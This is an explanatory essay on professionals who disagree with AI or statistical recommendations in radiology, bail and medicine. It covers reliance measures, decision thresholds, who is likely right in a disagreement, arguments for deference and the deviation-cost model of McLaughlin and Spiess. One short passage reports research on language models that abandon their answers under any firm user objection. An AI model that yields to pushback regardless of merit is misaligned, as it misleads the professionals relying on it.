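# When a Professional Disagrees with an AI Recommendation: Who Bears the Consequences

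## What counts as a disagreement and when it would be neutral

Doctors, judges, loan officers and many other professionals now see the output of an AI or statistical system when they make decisions. The system may estimate a risk or propose an action, but in most of these settings a person makes the final decision, and sometimes that person disagrees with the system. The consequences for the patient or defendant depend on the decision and how things turn out, but the consequences for the professional may also depend on whether the decision agreed with the system's output.

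In a simple case from emergency radiology, a radiologist reads a CT scan of a patient's head as normal, but software flags a bleed inside the skull on the same images. The radiologist must sign a report that says whether there is a bleed. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, found 305 such cases in a random sample of 3,409 brain scans from 67 Moscow medical centres. Two experts reviewed the images and found a bleed in 12 of the 305, so the other 293 flags were false alarms.

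### Override, deference and agreement

A disagreement is any case in which the professional's own judgment differs from the system's output. An override is narrower, because it requires a final decision against the system's recommendation. The 305 Moscow cases were not necessarily all overrides, since radiologists there could choose whether to consult the software. Khoruzhaya and colleagues note that those who missed the 12 bleeds had the flags available and, for unknown reasons, did not use them, so some may never have looked at the flags.

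A Stockholm study, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026), ran three systems on 3,902 head scans that the hospital's radiologists had already read without any such software. The first reader had missed 24 bleeds. The best system flagged 17 of them and raised 39 false alarms across the whole set. Those 17 cases were disagreements, but the readers had not overridden the system because they had no recommendation to reject.

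The European Union's AI Act uses the word in much the same way. In the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act's rule on human oversight requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The rule does not cover what happens to a person who does so.

Deference is the other way a disagreement can end: the professional thinks one thing and does what the system recommends. On file it looks the same as plain agreement. A radiologist who saw the bleed unaided and a radiologist who doubted the flag but reported a bleed anyway both leave behind a positive report that matches a positive flag. To tell them apart one has to know what each thought before seeing the output. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition of reliance,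 which is the probability

Pr(a = m | m ≠ h),

where a is the final decision, m is the machine's recommendation and h is what the human would have recommended alone. The condition after the bar does the work. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, agrees with the software from the start on 90, and gives way on 6 of the remaining 10. The final reports match the software 96% of the time, yet the reliance level is 60%.

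Working records seldom show what a professional thought before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large academic health system. The software moved flagged scans to the top of the queue and put an orange alert on the screen. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned when the flags were right or may have begun to defer to them.

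Experimenters who never asked participants for a first judgment can partly work around the problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a calculation that uses a control group without AI to find, for each case, the share of people who disagree with the system's recommendation. It then measures how far a second group, who saw the advice, moved towards it. This gives a rate for the group but does not show whether any one person deferred.

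### Predictions and recommendations

A flag for a bleed is a prediction, an estimate of how likely a bleed is. A recommendation adds a judgment about what to do. The flag implies a recommendation (to report the bleed, or at least to look again), and the two are easy to confuse in radiology because the radiologist and the system disagree about a fact, whether there is blood in the skull.

For bail decisions, by contrast, *Man and machine* (2026) models the system's prediction as a function of recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction uses those facts and other information that the system lacks. The decision itself is separate from both predictions, and judges may weigh other considerations in making it. A judge and a system can therefore agree that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court and still disagree about release.

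The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool used in many American courts, formally separates the risk estimate from the recommendation. It scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The scores alone do not direct a judge to release or detain anyone, according to the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. Local policymakers write a matrix that turns the scores into recommended conditions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of the randomized trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a fixed formula combined the scores with other information, such as the local tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Some of those overrides may have come from a different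 view of the risk and others from a different view of what the risk called for, but the percentage doesn't show how many were of each kind.

The recommendation can also change while the prediction stays the same. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop the older kind of formula and to recommend neither detention nor money bail in any matrix. A judge who sets cash bail for a defendant with high scores may be following the recommendation under an older formula, but the same order departs from it under a newer matrix, even though the scores are the same.

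The same risk score can lead to different recommendations, depending on where the cutoff is set. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a Kentucky law that from June 2011 recommended release without money bail for every defendant who scored below 14 on a 24-point checklist. About 90% of cases fell below that cutoff, but judges had been granting such terms in only 32%. With the same checklist and predictions, a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Doctors and AI systems can differ in this way too, since treatment involves values as well as facts, as Pozzi and Jongsma argue in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

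### Four ways a disagreement can end

Researchers have not agreed on names for the possible outcomes of a disagreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three naming schemes. Accepting correct AI advice after an initial error is "appropriate reliance" in one, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. To examine who bears the consequences, it is enough to know whether the professional overrode the AI or deferred to it, and whether that was right.

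*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a choice between a safe action, such as ordering a test or detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as sending the patient home or releasing the defendant. The risky action does harm in the bad state, when the patient has the disease or the defendant would commit a crime or miss court. The table uses the radiologist's case, in which the system flags a bleed and so recommends the safe action.

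| How the disagreement ends | Who suffers harm | Who is exposed | Does anyone learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override, rightly: no bleed | Nobody; the patient avoids needless tests | Nobody, unless someone audits overrides | Rarely. Nothing further happens |
| Override, wrongly: a bleed | The patient, whose bleed goes untreated | The radiologist, with a contrary flag on file | Often, if the patient gets worse; otherwise only if someone rechecks the scan |
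| Deference, rightly: a bleed | Nobody | Nobody | They learn of the bleed, seldom of the radiologist's doubt |
| Deference, wrongly: no bleed | The patient, through needless tests or treatment | The radiologist, who can point to the flag; possibly the hospital or the software's maker | Sometimes, when a further test finds nothing |

The case in the first row is probably the most common of the four where false alarms are frequent, and it leaves the least evidence. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, the software wrongly flagged 101 scans, often because of thickened membranes, dense tumours or image artifacts, while the attending radiologists missed none of the bleeds that it flagged correctly. A doctor who dismisses such a false flag is right, but nothing that later happens to the patient will show it.

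Even wrong overrides can go unnoticed. Experts found the 12 missed bleeds in Moscow, most of them small, by rechecking a sample of less than 1% of the 439,542 scans the software had processed. Follow-up imaging is no substitute for such a recheck, because only 3.8% of patients in the lung-clot data of Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues came back for another scan within 30 days.

Whether an error is visible depends more on the action taken than on who was right. When a system recommends release and the judge detains the defendant instead, the defendant has no chance to miss court. Albright points out that nobody can then assess whether detention was correct. The error that reaches the newspapers is a release that ends in a new arrest, whether the system recommended release or detention.

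### The decision threshold

Whether a professional ought to override depends on how likely the bad state is and on how bad each kind of error would be. Let c1 be the cost of needless caution and c2 the cost of a missed danger, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of the bad state, the risky action has an expected cost of p × c2 and the safe action an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1. The two are equal at

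p = c1 / (c1 + c2).

The safe action is better when p is above this decision threshold. With c1 = 1 and c2 = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At p = 15%, the risky action has an average loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 and the safe action 0.85, so the doctor should send the patient home. At p = 25%, the average losses are 1.00 and 0.75, respectively, so the doctor should order the test.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two such thresholds for medicine, one between withholding treatment and testing, and one between testing and treating straight away. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's values from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times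 as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

In the earlier disagreement, the judge and the system might both put the defendant's risk at 15%. If the policymakers behind the recommendation set the threshold for detention at 10% and the judge's own is 20%, the system recommends detention and the judge releases, though neither has made an error about the defendant.

The rule also applies to the 305 disputed scans in Moscow, about 4% of which had a bleed. If a radiologist knew nothing else about them, a threshold of 20% would favour reading them all as normal. Calling for caution becomes the better policy once a missed bleed counts as more than about 24 times as bad as needless caution. A ratio that high is plausible if the caution consists only of a colleague's second look at the images.

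### The test of neutrality

The costs c1 and c2 fall on patients, defendants and the public, but professionals also face consequences of their own. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, who spoke of lawsuits, lost licences and damage to their credibility. One interviewee described judges who hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could become a political liability at the next election.

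A disagreement is neutral when these personal costs depend on the decision and its outcome, not on whether the decision matched the recommendation. The test is to hold the decision, the evidence and the outcome fixed, change only the recommendation, and see whether the professional's personal costs change. For example, a radiologist might report a scan as normal when the patient has a bleed. The disagreement was neutral if the complaint, the damages and the conversation with the head of department would be the same whether the software had flagged the scan or cleared it. Experiments with mock jurors use a similar comparison. In the notation of McLaughlin and Spiess, a neutral loss is a function of the outcome and the action alone. If the loss also depends on the recommendation, an error against advice can carry an extra loss, the deviation cost. The test can also fail because following the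 recommendation carries the extra cost, as it would for the judge who fears the voters' reaction to having relied on a machine.

A recommendation can change what a professional does and still be neutral, because it carries information. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish two effects. A recommendation can change the professional's estimate of p, and it can change the threshold that the professional compares with p. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 20% puts the chance of a bleed at 10%, sees a flag, revises the estimate to 25% and orders a further test. Hospitals buy such software for this purpose. If the flag raises the estimate only to 15%, the patient should still go home. A doctor who orders the test anyway, for fear of the personal consequences of missing a bleed with a flag on file, has lowered the threshold.

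An AI's flag is itself evidence, so holding the evidence fixed takes care. A radiologist who ignored a reliable flag had more reason to look again than one who never received a flag, and part of any extra blame may be for not looking again. The cleanest comparison keeps the AI's prediction the same and varies only its recommendation.

Kentucky came close to running this comparison when a June 2011 law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Court officers could already give judges each defendant's risk level by phone, and the state kept calculating it the same way. Albright reasons that if the recommendation mattered only as information, bail decisions should not have changed. Release without money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. However, the law also required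 judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had used in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for that, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among cases near the cut-off.

Judges could override the recommendation with only a few words to the officer on the phone, so paperwork is unlikely to explain the change. Albright attributes it to judges being able to pass on some of the blame if they follow the recommendation and the defendant reoffends. The figures fit that account, but they don't show what consequences judges would have faced for deciding differently. Some judges may instead have taken the new law as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

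## What a disagreement shows about who is right

On yes/no questions, a system that is right more often than a professional will also be right in most of their disagreements. The size of that majority depends on how accurate each is and on whether they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

### The odds given a disagreement

Suppose the question is whether a scan shows a bleed. The system is right in 90% of cases and the professional in 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all cases, and the professional alone in 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. They therefore disagree in 0.26 of cases, and the chance that the system is right, given a disagreement, is

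0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

The professional and the system often make errors on the same cases, since a faint bleed, for example, can be hard for both to see. Suppose both are right in 76% of cases, instead of the 72% expected if their errors were independent. Then the system alone is right in 90% − 76% = 14% of cases, and the professional alone in 80% − 76% = 4%. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right rises to 14/18, or about 78%.

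| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 760 |
| Only the system right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the professional right | 80 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |

In both columns, a professional who always deferred would gain 100 correct decisions per 1,000, which equals the ten-point gap in accuracy. The overlap affects how many good overrides are available, with 80 in the first column and 40 in the second. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Max Planck study of over 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic case descriptions. In that study, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of error.

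Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time in the first column (720 of 740) and 93% in the second. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) warn that agreement on a wrong answer can strengthen a doctor's mistaken confidence. They also point out that both sides of a disagreement can be wrong, which is possible when there are more than two answers.

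### Average accuracy and the single case

The 69% figure averages two kinds of disagreement. In one, the system flags a scan that the radiologist reads as normal. In the other, the system clears a scan on which the radiologist sees a bleed. The figure is 69% for both kinds if half of all scans show a bleed and each party's accuracy is the same on scans with a bleed as on scans without one.

Most scans do not show a bleed, however. Suppose that 50 in 1,000 do, with the same accuracies and independent errors. The system flags 85 scans that the radiologist reads as normal, and only 9 of them have a bleed, so the system is right in about 11% of these disagreements. It clears 175 scans on which the radiologist reports a bleed, and it is right about 171 of them, or 98%. Overall, the system is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, which is 69% again. A radiologist who applied this 69% average to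 a scan that only the system flagged would badly overestimate the chance of a bleed. That chance can be even lower in practice, as with the Moscow flags described earlier, about 4% of which were correct.

The doctor's decision should depend on how bad each possible error would be, as well as on the probability of a bleed. In the earlier setting where half of all scans show a bleed, if the system clears a patient whose scan looks abnormal to the doctor, there is still a 31% chance of a bleed. The system is probably right, but 31% is above the 20% threshold used earlier, so the doctor should override it and order the test.

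### What the professional may know that the system does not

A professional may also have seen or heard something that never reached the system. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring without drugs. The system has the scan and perhaps the patient's record, but Dr. Parker can also see that the patient is stable and knows that the patient is worried about bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners.

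Dr. Parker knows that the patient is stable, which is evidence about how dangerous the clot is. Dr. Parker also knows that the patient fears bleeding. That fear reflects what the patient wants and affects how much weight to give each kind of harm, so it could justify an override even if the system's prediction were perfect.

Evidence about the facts has to be fairly strong to reverse the odds. In the last example, the odds were 18 to 8 against a bleed. Suppose the doctor now learns of a symptom that occurs in 60% of patients with a bleed and 20% of those without one. The symptom is three times as common with a bleed, so the odds become 18 to 24, and the chance of a bleed rises from 31% to 57%. Any clue more than 2.25 times as common with a bleed as without one would have made a bleed more likely than not. With overlapping errors, the odds start at 14 to 4 against a bleed, and the same symptom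 changes them to 14 to 12. The chance of a bleed is then 46%, so the system is still more likely to be right.

Overriding in the other direction takes much stronger evidence. If the system flags a bleed and the doctor doubts it, the odds are 18 to 8 in favour of a bleed. If the doctor will send the patient home only when the chance of a bleed is no higher than 20%, those odds must fall to 1 to 4, which takes a clue nine times as common in patients without a bleed as in patients with one.

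These calculations hold only if neither the system nor the doctor's first judgment has already taken the symptom into account. Otherwise, multiplying the odds by three counts the symptom twice. Adjusting the odds for a doctor's trained gut feeling would also count it twice, because that feeling is part of why the doctor is right 80% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of information matters. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal scans by De Fauw and colleagues (2018), in which a deep learning system had an error rate of 5.5% and the two best specialists had rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient history and clinical notes, as they ordinarily would. Bjerring and Busch expect the clinicians' advantage from this extra information to fade, since future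 systems may have access to more information than any expert.

### The argument for deference

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion than the probabilities alone support. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The system is more reliable than the professional on this kind of question.
2. When two judges disagree, one should follow the more reliable one.
3. The professional should therefore set their own view aside and adopt the system's.

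Bjerring and Busch assume that AI will eventually outperform the best practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. They compare the specialist's position at that point to that of a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan and adopts a specialist's opinion. If the comparison holds, the specialist is also obliged to follow the system, other things being equal. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a case in which a dermatologist and a system are equally confident in different diagnoses. One argument for deferring to the system is that it probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

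The second premise also has a moral version. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on AI for detecting melanoma, suggests that doctors who must act in their patients' best interests cannot ethically prefer a source they know to be less accurate. That rules out ignoring the more accurate source, but doctors could still use both.

The third step is preemption, the view that an authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons instead of being added to them. Philosophers such as Linda Zagzebski developed this view for human authorities, and Lange (2025) describes it in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. The argument for it is based on track records. If the system is right more often than the professional, any compromise between their judgments risks lowering accuracy. In the example with independent errors, a professional who always deferred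 would be right 90% of the time, while one who overrode the system in a random half of the disagreements would be right 85% of the time.

### Whether the system is more reliable in this case

The first premise is true of many systems on average, but an override concerns one patient and one doctor. Berz notes that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one. In the Max Planck study, groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, so the other 15% did at least as well. If a doctor is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a system with 90% accuracy will be right in only 32% of their disagreements. But it is hard for doctors to know whether they are more accurate than the system. Berz observes that systems rarely come with the figures needed to compare them, and doctors can't simply assume they are in the top 15%.

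The patient may also differ from the people whose data trained the system. Berz cites studies in which models widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, and explains that models trained on historical records often do poorly with unusual patients, such as those with abnormal vital signs. A system can do poorly with such patients and still have high overall accuracy. If it is right for 75% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and for about 91% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 90%. For a patient in the small group, a professional with 80% accuracy is more likely to be right than the system, which is right in only 43% of their disagreements.

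The doctor may find unusual patients harder too. If the doctor's accuracy in the small group also fell, to 65%, the system would again be right in most disagreements. So the doctor needs some reason to think that the system's accuracy has fallen more than their own, beyond the fact that the patient is unlike the training data.

### Opaque reasons and epistemic peers

The second premise takes into account only a judge's track record, but people who disagree usually have more to go on. The review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* describes how two equally experienced doctors can explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's errors and blind spots. Many AI systems give only a score or a highlighted region, and even their designers may be unable to say why a particular scan received its score.

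Opacity does not by itself weaken the argument from track records, because a system that is right in 69% of disagreements has that record whether or not anyone can explain its output. But without an explanation, the professional loses a way of telling which disagreements belong to the other 31%. A doctor who has noticed an unusual symptom, for example, cannot tell whether the system has already taken it into account. Lange worries that users will assume it has, because the system is so often right.

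A better display could help with this. Berz suggests that a screen showing a malignancy risk of 0.72 could also list the features behind the estimate, such as the lesion's size and growth rate. It could include the margin of uncertainty and whether the patient falls outside the range of the training data. A doctor could then see whether the clue was new. But Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can give users a false sense of justification.

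Professionals can now also argue with some systems, since language models respond to objections. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that earlier research studied how people defer to AI, not how models behave when users push back. If a model changes its answer only when an objection is sound, the change is evidence that the professional is right, but if it gives way to any firm objection, a doctor learns nothing about the patient from the change.

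Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally competent and well informed on a question. When peers disagree, some philosophers hold that each should give the other's view as much weight as their own, while others hold that each may keep their own view. Under the formula used above, two equally accurate judges are each right in half of their disagreements, whether their accuracy is 60% or 99%.

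*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a method that suits cases where the clinician and the system are peers. The method adds the probabilities that the two assign to each diagnosis, then rescales the results so that they total 100%. If the clinician gives one disease 80% and the system gives it 20%, the result is 50%. Because this gives both sides the same weight, it is the wrong method when one of them is known to be much more reliable.

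Researchers dispute whether an AI system can be a peer. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, doubt that a conflict with an AI counts as peer disagreement, because the system does not reach its output by weighing reasons it could share with the doctor. They propose a second doctor's opinion instead. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack abilities an expert must have, but that a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a hybrid with it that qualifies as an expert.

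These objections weaken the argument for deference less than they may seem to. A thermometer is nobody's peer and gives no reasons, yet a nurse who thinks a patient feels cool should usually believe a reading of 39°C. Majszak and Sartori (2026) similarly argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. They add that the categories of scientific instrument and expert may overlap in the case of AI. The argument for deference requires the system to be reliable on the question at hand, whether or not it counts as a peer.

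### Setting one's own view aside

The step from following the better judge to discarding one's own evidence is harder to defend. Lange rejects it in favour of a total-evidence view, in which the system's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. Doctors following this view would still defer by default to a system with a proven advantage. They would hold back or reconsider in four situations:

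- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it;
- the doctor has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition involves private information, but Lange does not say how strong the independent reasons must be. In the earlier calculation, a symptom three times as common in patients with a bleed was strong enough to reverse the odds when errors were independent, but not when they overlapped. A doctor who overrode the system on every new piece of information, however weak, would lose accuracy.

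The dispute between preemption and total evidence therefore depends partly on whether professionals can pick the right disagreements to override. If a professional overrides the system in 60 of the 260 disagreements per 1,000 cases and is right in 40 of them, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, which is better than either party could achieve alone. If only 20 of the 60 overrides were right, accuracy would fall to 88%, and the professional would have done better to follow the preemption rule. Hospitals and courts can find out which example describes their own staff only by checking overrides against outcomes.

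Lange also argues that professionals should stay engaged because those who always defer to the system may lose the skill needed to notice when it is wrong. A rule that maximises accuracy this year could therefore lead to fewer good overrides later. This gives hospitals a reason to tolerate some wrong overrides, though it does not show that any given override is right.

Pozzi and colleagues object to the idea that somebody must be the authority. After seeing the system's recommendation, Dr. Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither the doctor nor the system had proposed at first. This is sensible when there is a middle course, as there often is in treatment. A judge may also be able to release a defendant with conditions, but a radiologist must still say whether there is a bleed.

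Bjerring and Busch allow that a doctor's practical know-how may explain why the doctor "can be excused" from following a superior system, which implies that not following it needs an excuse. Pozzi and colleagues also object that this wording puts the burden of proof on the doctor and treats clinical judgment as a second-rate source from the start.

### Reasons owed to the patient

Professionals also have to explain their judgments to someone. Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary, whose doctor uses a highly accurate system that puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. The estimate draws on hundreds of variables, and no one can reconstruct how they led to it. If the doctor defers to the system, the doctor can tell Mary the number but can't usefully explain why it is so high. The problem is worse if the system then ranks removing both breasts far above the hormonal treatment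 she would prefer. She has to decide whether to accept a life-changing operation without knowing why the alternative scored so badly.

Bjerring and Busch conclude that deference to such a system conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. The philosopher Alex London, whom they quote, argues that medicine is often opaque anyway, since doctors prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons and few patients object. Bjerring and Busch answer that a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how large the effect was, whereas a network might rely on a mixture of coffee consumption, hair colour and trips to Italy that nobody can make sense of.

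That answer seems too strong. A good validation study can also report the age and sex of the people a system was tested on and how often it was right about patients like Mary. This would give her roughly the kind of information a drug trial gives, though it would not explain why her own risk is high. Berz takes a similar view of consent in English law. Patients need not understand how a system works, but they should know when it plays a meaningful part in their care. If a system is known to be less reliable for a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may also have to disclose that risk.

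A doctor who overrides the system owes the patient reasons as well. Pozzi and colleagues argue that if Dr. Parker agrees with the system about the clot but not about the treatment, Dr. Parker should tell the patient about the clot and keep monitoring it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, argues that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it. For example, a clinician might accept a recommendation because the system has been accurate on similar patients, or reject one because the patient has a symptom that the system never received.

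### Being wrong and being to blame

None of these probabilities shows that a professional who disagrees has done anything wrong. Berz explains that English negligence law makes doctors liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making a wrong one as such. The same distinction holds outside the law. The doctor with the 57% chance of being right has good reason to override the system, but someone who overrides only in such cases will still be wrong 43% of the time. Another doctor might dismiss a flag without looking at the scan and turn out to be right, as most doctors who dismissed flags in a setting like Moscow's would be, but if either doctor deserves blame, it is the one who didn't look.

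## Why an error made against advice costs more

A doctor who overrides the system for good reason can still be wrong, and may then face a penalty for deviating from its recommendation, on top of the usual consequences of an error. Expecting this penalty changes doctors' decisions, so it can harm patients even if no doctor ever incurs it.

### The model step by step

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a designer, such as a hospital or a court system, chooses how the AI system makes its recommendations, and a professional decides the individual cases.

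1. The designer fixes a rule that turns the system's information into one of two recommendations, "safe" or "risky".
2. A case arrives. The professional and the system share some information about it, such as a defendant's record, and each also has a private signal. The judge hears the defendant answer questions in court, while the system draws on patterns in a large database of past defendants.
3. The professional sees the shared information, the private human signal and the recommendation, then chooses the safe or the risky action.
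4. The state turns out to be good or bad, and both players bear their losses.

The designer and the professional both know how often each combination of signals goes with a bad outcome, so the professional reads the recommendation correctly. They also assign the same basic losses to errors, c1 for needless caution and c2 for a missed danger. The professional bears a further loss, Δ2, after taking a risky action against a "safe" recommendation that ends badly, or Δ1 after taking a safe action against a "risky" recommendation that proves needless. The designer does not count these deviation costs.

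With c1 = 1, c2 = 4, Δ1 = 0 and Δ2 = 5, the losses are as follows. Correct decisions cost nothing.

| Recommendation | Error | Designer's loss | Professional's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Needless caution | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Missed danger | 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Risky | Needless caution | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | Missed danger | 4 | 4 |

After a "safe" recommendation, the risky action costs the professional p × (c2 + Δ2) on average, and the safe action costs (1 − p) × c1. The two are equal at

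p = c1 / (c1 + c2 + Δ2).

After a "risky" recommendation, the extra loss attaches to caution instead, and the threshold becomes

p = (c1 + Δ1) / (c1 + c2 + Δ1).

In the example, the threshold after a "safe" recommendation falls from the usual 20% to 1/10, or 10%. The threshold after a "risky" recommendation stays at 20% because Δ1 is zero. If Δ1 were 1, this threshold would rise to 2/6, or about 33%.

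Suppose the system flags a patient and the doctor, after taking the flag into account, puts the risk at 15%. The doctor's expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for sending the patient home and 0.85 for ordering the test, so the doctor orders the test. The expected loss the designer cares about is then 0.85, but it would have been 0.60 if the doctor had sent the patient home.

The deviation cost leads the doctor to test every flagged patient whose risk lies between 10% and 20% instead of sending them home. Close to 20%, the two actions are almost equally good, so the switch does little harm. Just above 10%, testing has an expected loss of about 0.90, compared with 0.40 for sending the patient home. The deviation cost therefore does the most damage to patients whom the doctor was fairly confident could go home.

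McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a higher deviation cost never reduces adherence to a given set of recommendations and never reduces the designer's expected loss. As the cost grows without limit, professionals override only when they are certain. A system can then do more harm than no system. If its flags were pure noise, a doctor without a deviation cost would ignore them and nothing would change. With a deviation cost of 5, the doctor would test every flagged patient at 15%, with an avoidable average loss of 0.25 per patient.

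### A flat cost on every override

A hospital might require a written reason or a call to a supervisor for every override, however the case turns out. McLaughlin and Spiess include such flat costs in a variant of the model. If f is the flat cost, the threshold is (c1 − f) / (c1 + c2) after a "safe" recommendation and (c1 + f) / (c1 + c2) after a "risky" one, limited to between 0% and 100%.

A flat cost of 0.5 lowers the first threshold to 10%, as the deviation cost of 5 did. The professional makes the same decisions under either cost but bears a different burden. Suppose a doctor overrides flags on 100 patients who each have a 1% risk. With a flat cost, the doctor bears 50 in total, nearly all of it for decisions that were right. With a cost that applies only to errors, the doctor bears 5 on average.

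If both costs triple, they lead to different decisions. The cost on errors lowers the threshold to 5%, and a doctor who is sure enough will still override. The flat cost, now 1.5, exceeds the cost of needless caution, so the threshold falls to zero and the doctor orders tests even for patients known to be healthy. McLaughlin and Spiess consider the flat cost a less realistic description of lawsuits or public anger, but it fits rules that an employer imposes whatever the outcome.

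### Backlash and loss aversion

McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why professionals might have a deviation cost, the first of which is institutional. After a bad outcome, a doctor who went against an algorithmic standard can expect closer scrutiny of whether the treatment departed from accepted practice. People who evaluate American judges look at the reasoning in written opinions and are supposed to ignore later outcomes, but they often know those outcomes and may be influenced by them. A manager can more easily explain a disappointing hire if the pre-employment test was favourable.

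These pressures apply mainly to the risky action. An insurer may complain about a needless test, but a lawsuit is unlikely. A manager who rejects a good applicant and a judge who detains a harmless defendant are equally safe, because their errors stay hidden. The institutional account therefore predicts a large Δ2 and a small Δ1.

Albright collects anecdotes that fit this pattern. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about ignoring a high-risk alert for self-harm, worried about how it would look to "just" let the person go.

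The other reason is psychological and would apply even if no one reviewed the decision. Prospect theory, a widely used account of how people choose under risk, holds that people judge results against a reference point and mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess take the recommended action as the reference point. Compared with following a "safe" recommendation, a doctor gains 1 by sending a healthy patient home and loses 4 by sending an ill patient home. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the loss of 4 counts as 9, and the doctor will send the patient home only if the risk of illness is below 10%, the same threshold that a deviation cost of 5 produces.

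Loss aversion and backlash predict different choices after a "risky" recommendation. With loss aversion, the same factor of 2.25 makes needless caution feel like a loss of 2.25 instead of 1, which raises the threshold for testing to 2.25/6.25, or 36%. A doctor reassured by the system would then send home a patient with a 30% risk, even though the expected loss is 1.20, compared with 0.70 for testing. Fear of a lawsuit gives the doctor no reason to make that choice.

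Elections help separate the effect of backlash from that of loss aversion, because loss aversion should not change as a vote approaches. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied American bail judges who run for re-election in contested partisan races. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. This suggests that the prospect of voters' anger helps discourage judges from going against a recommendation, although judges might also become harsher before an election without any recommendation.

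### Recommending less often

If a deviation cost makes professionals follow "safe" recommendations too readily, the designer can issue fewer of them. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is the right adjustment when the deviation cost is small and some regularity conditions hold. Their simplest example gives an idea of how much it helps. The professional and the system each have a signal that the other can't see, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The state is bad whenever the two signals add up to at least 1.

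With error costs of 1 and 4 and the best cut-offs in each case, the average loss works out as follows.

| What the professional receives | No deviation cost | Deviation cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 0.200 | 0.206 |
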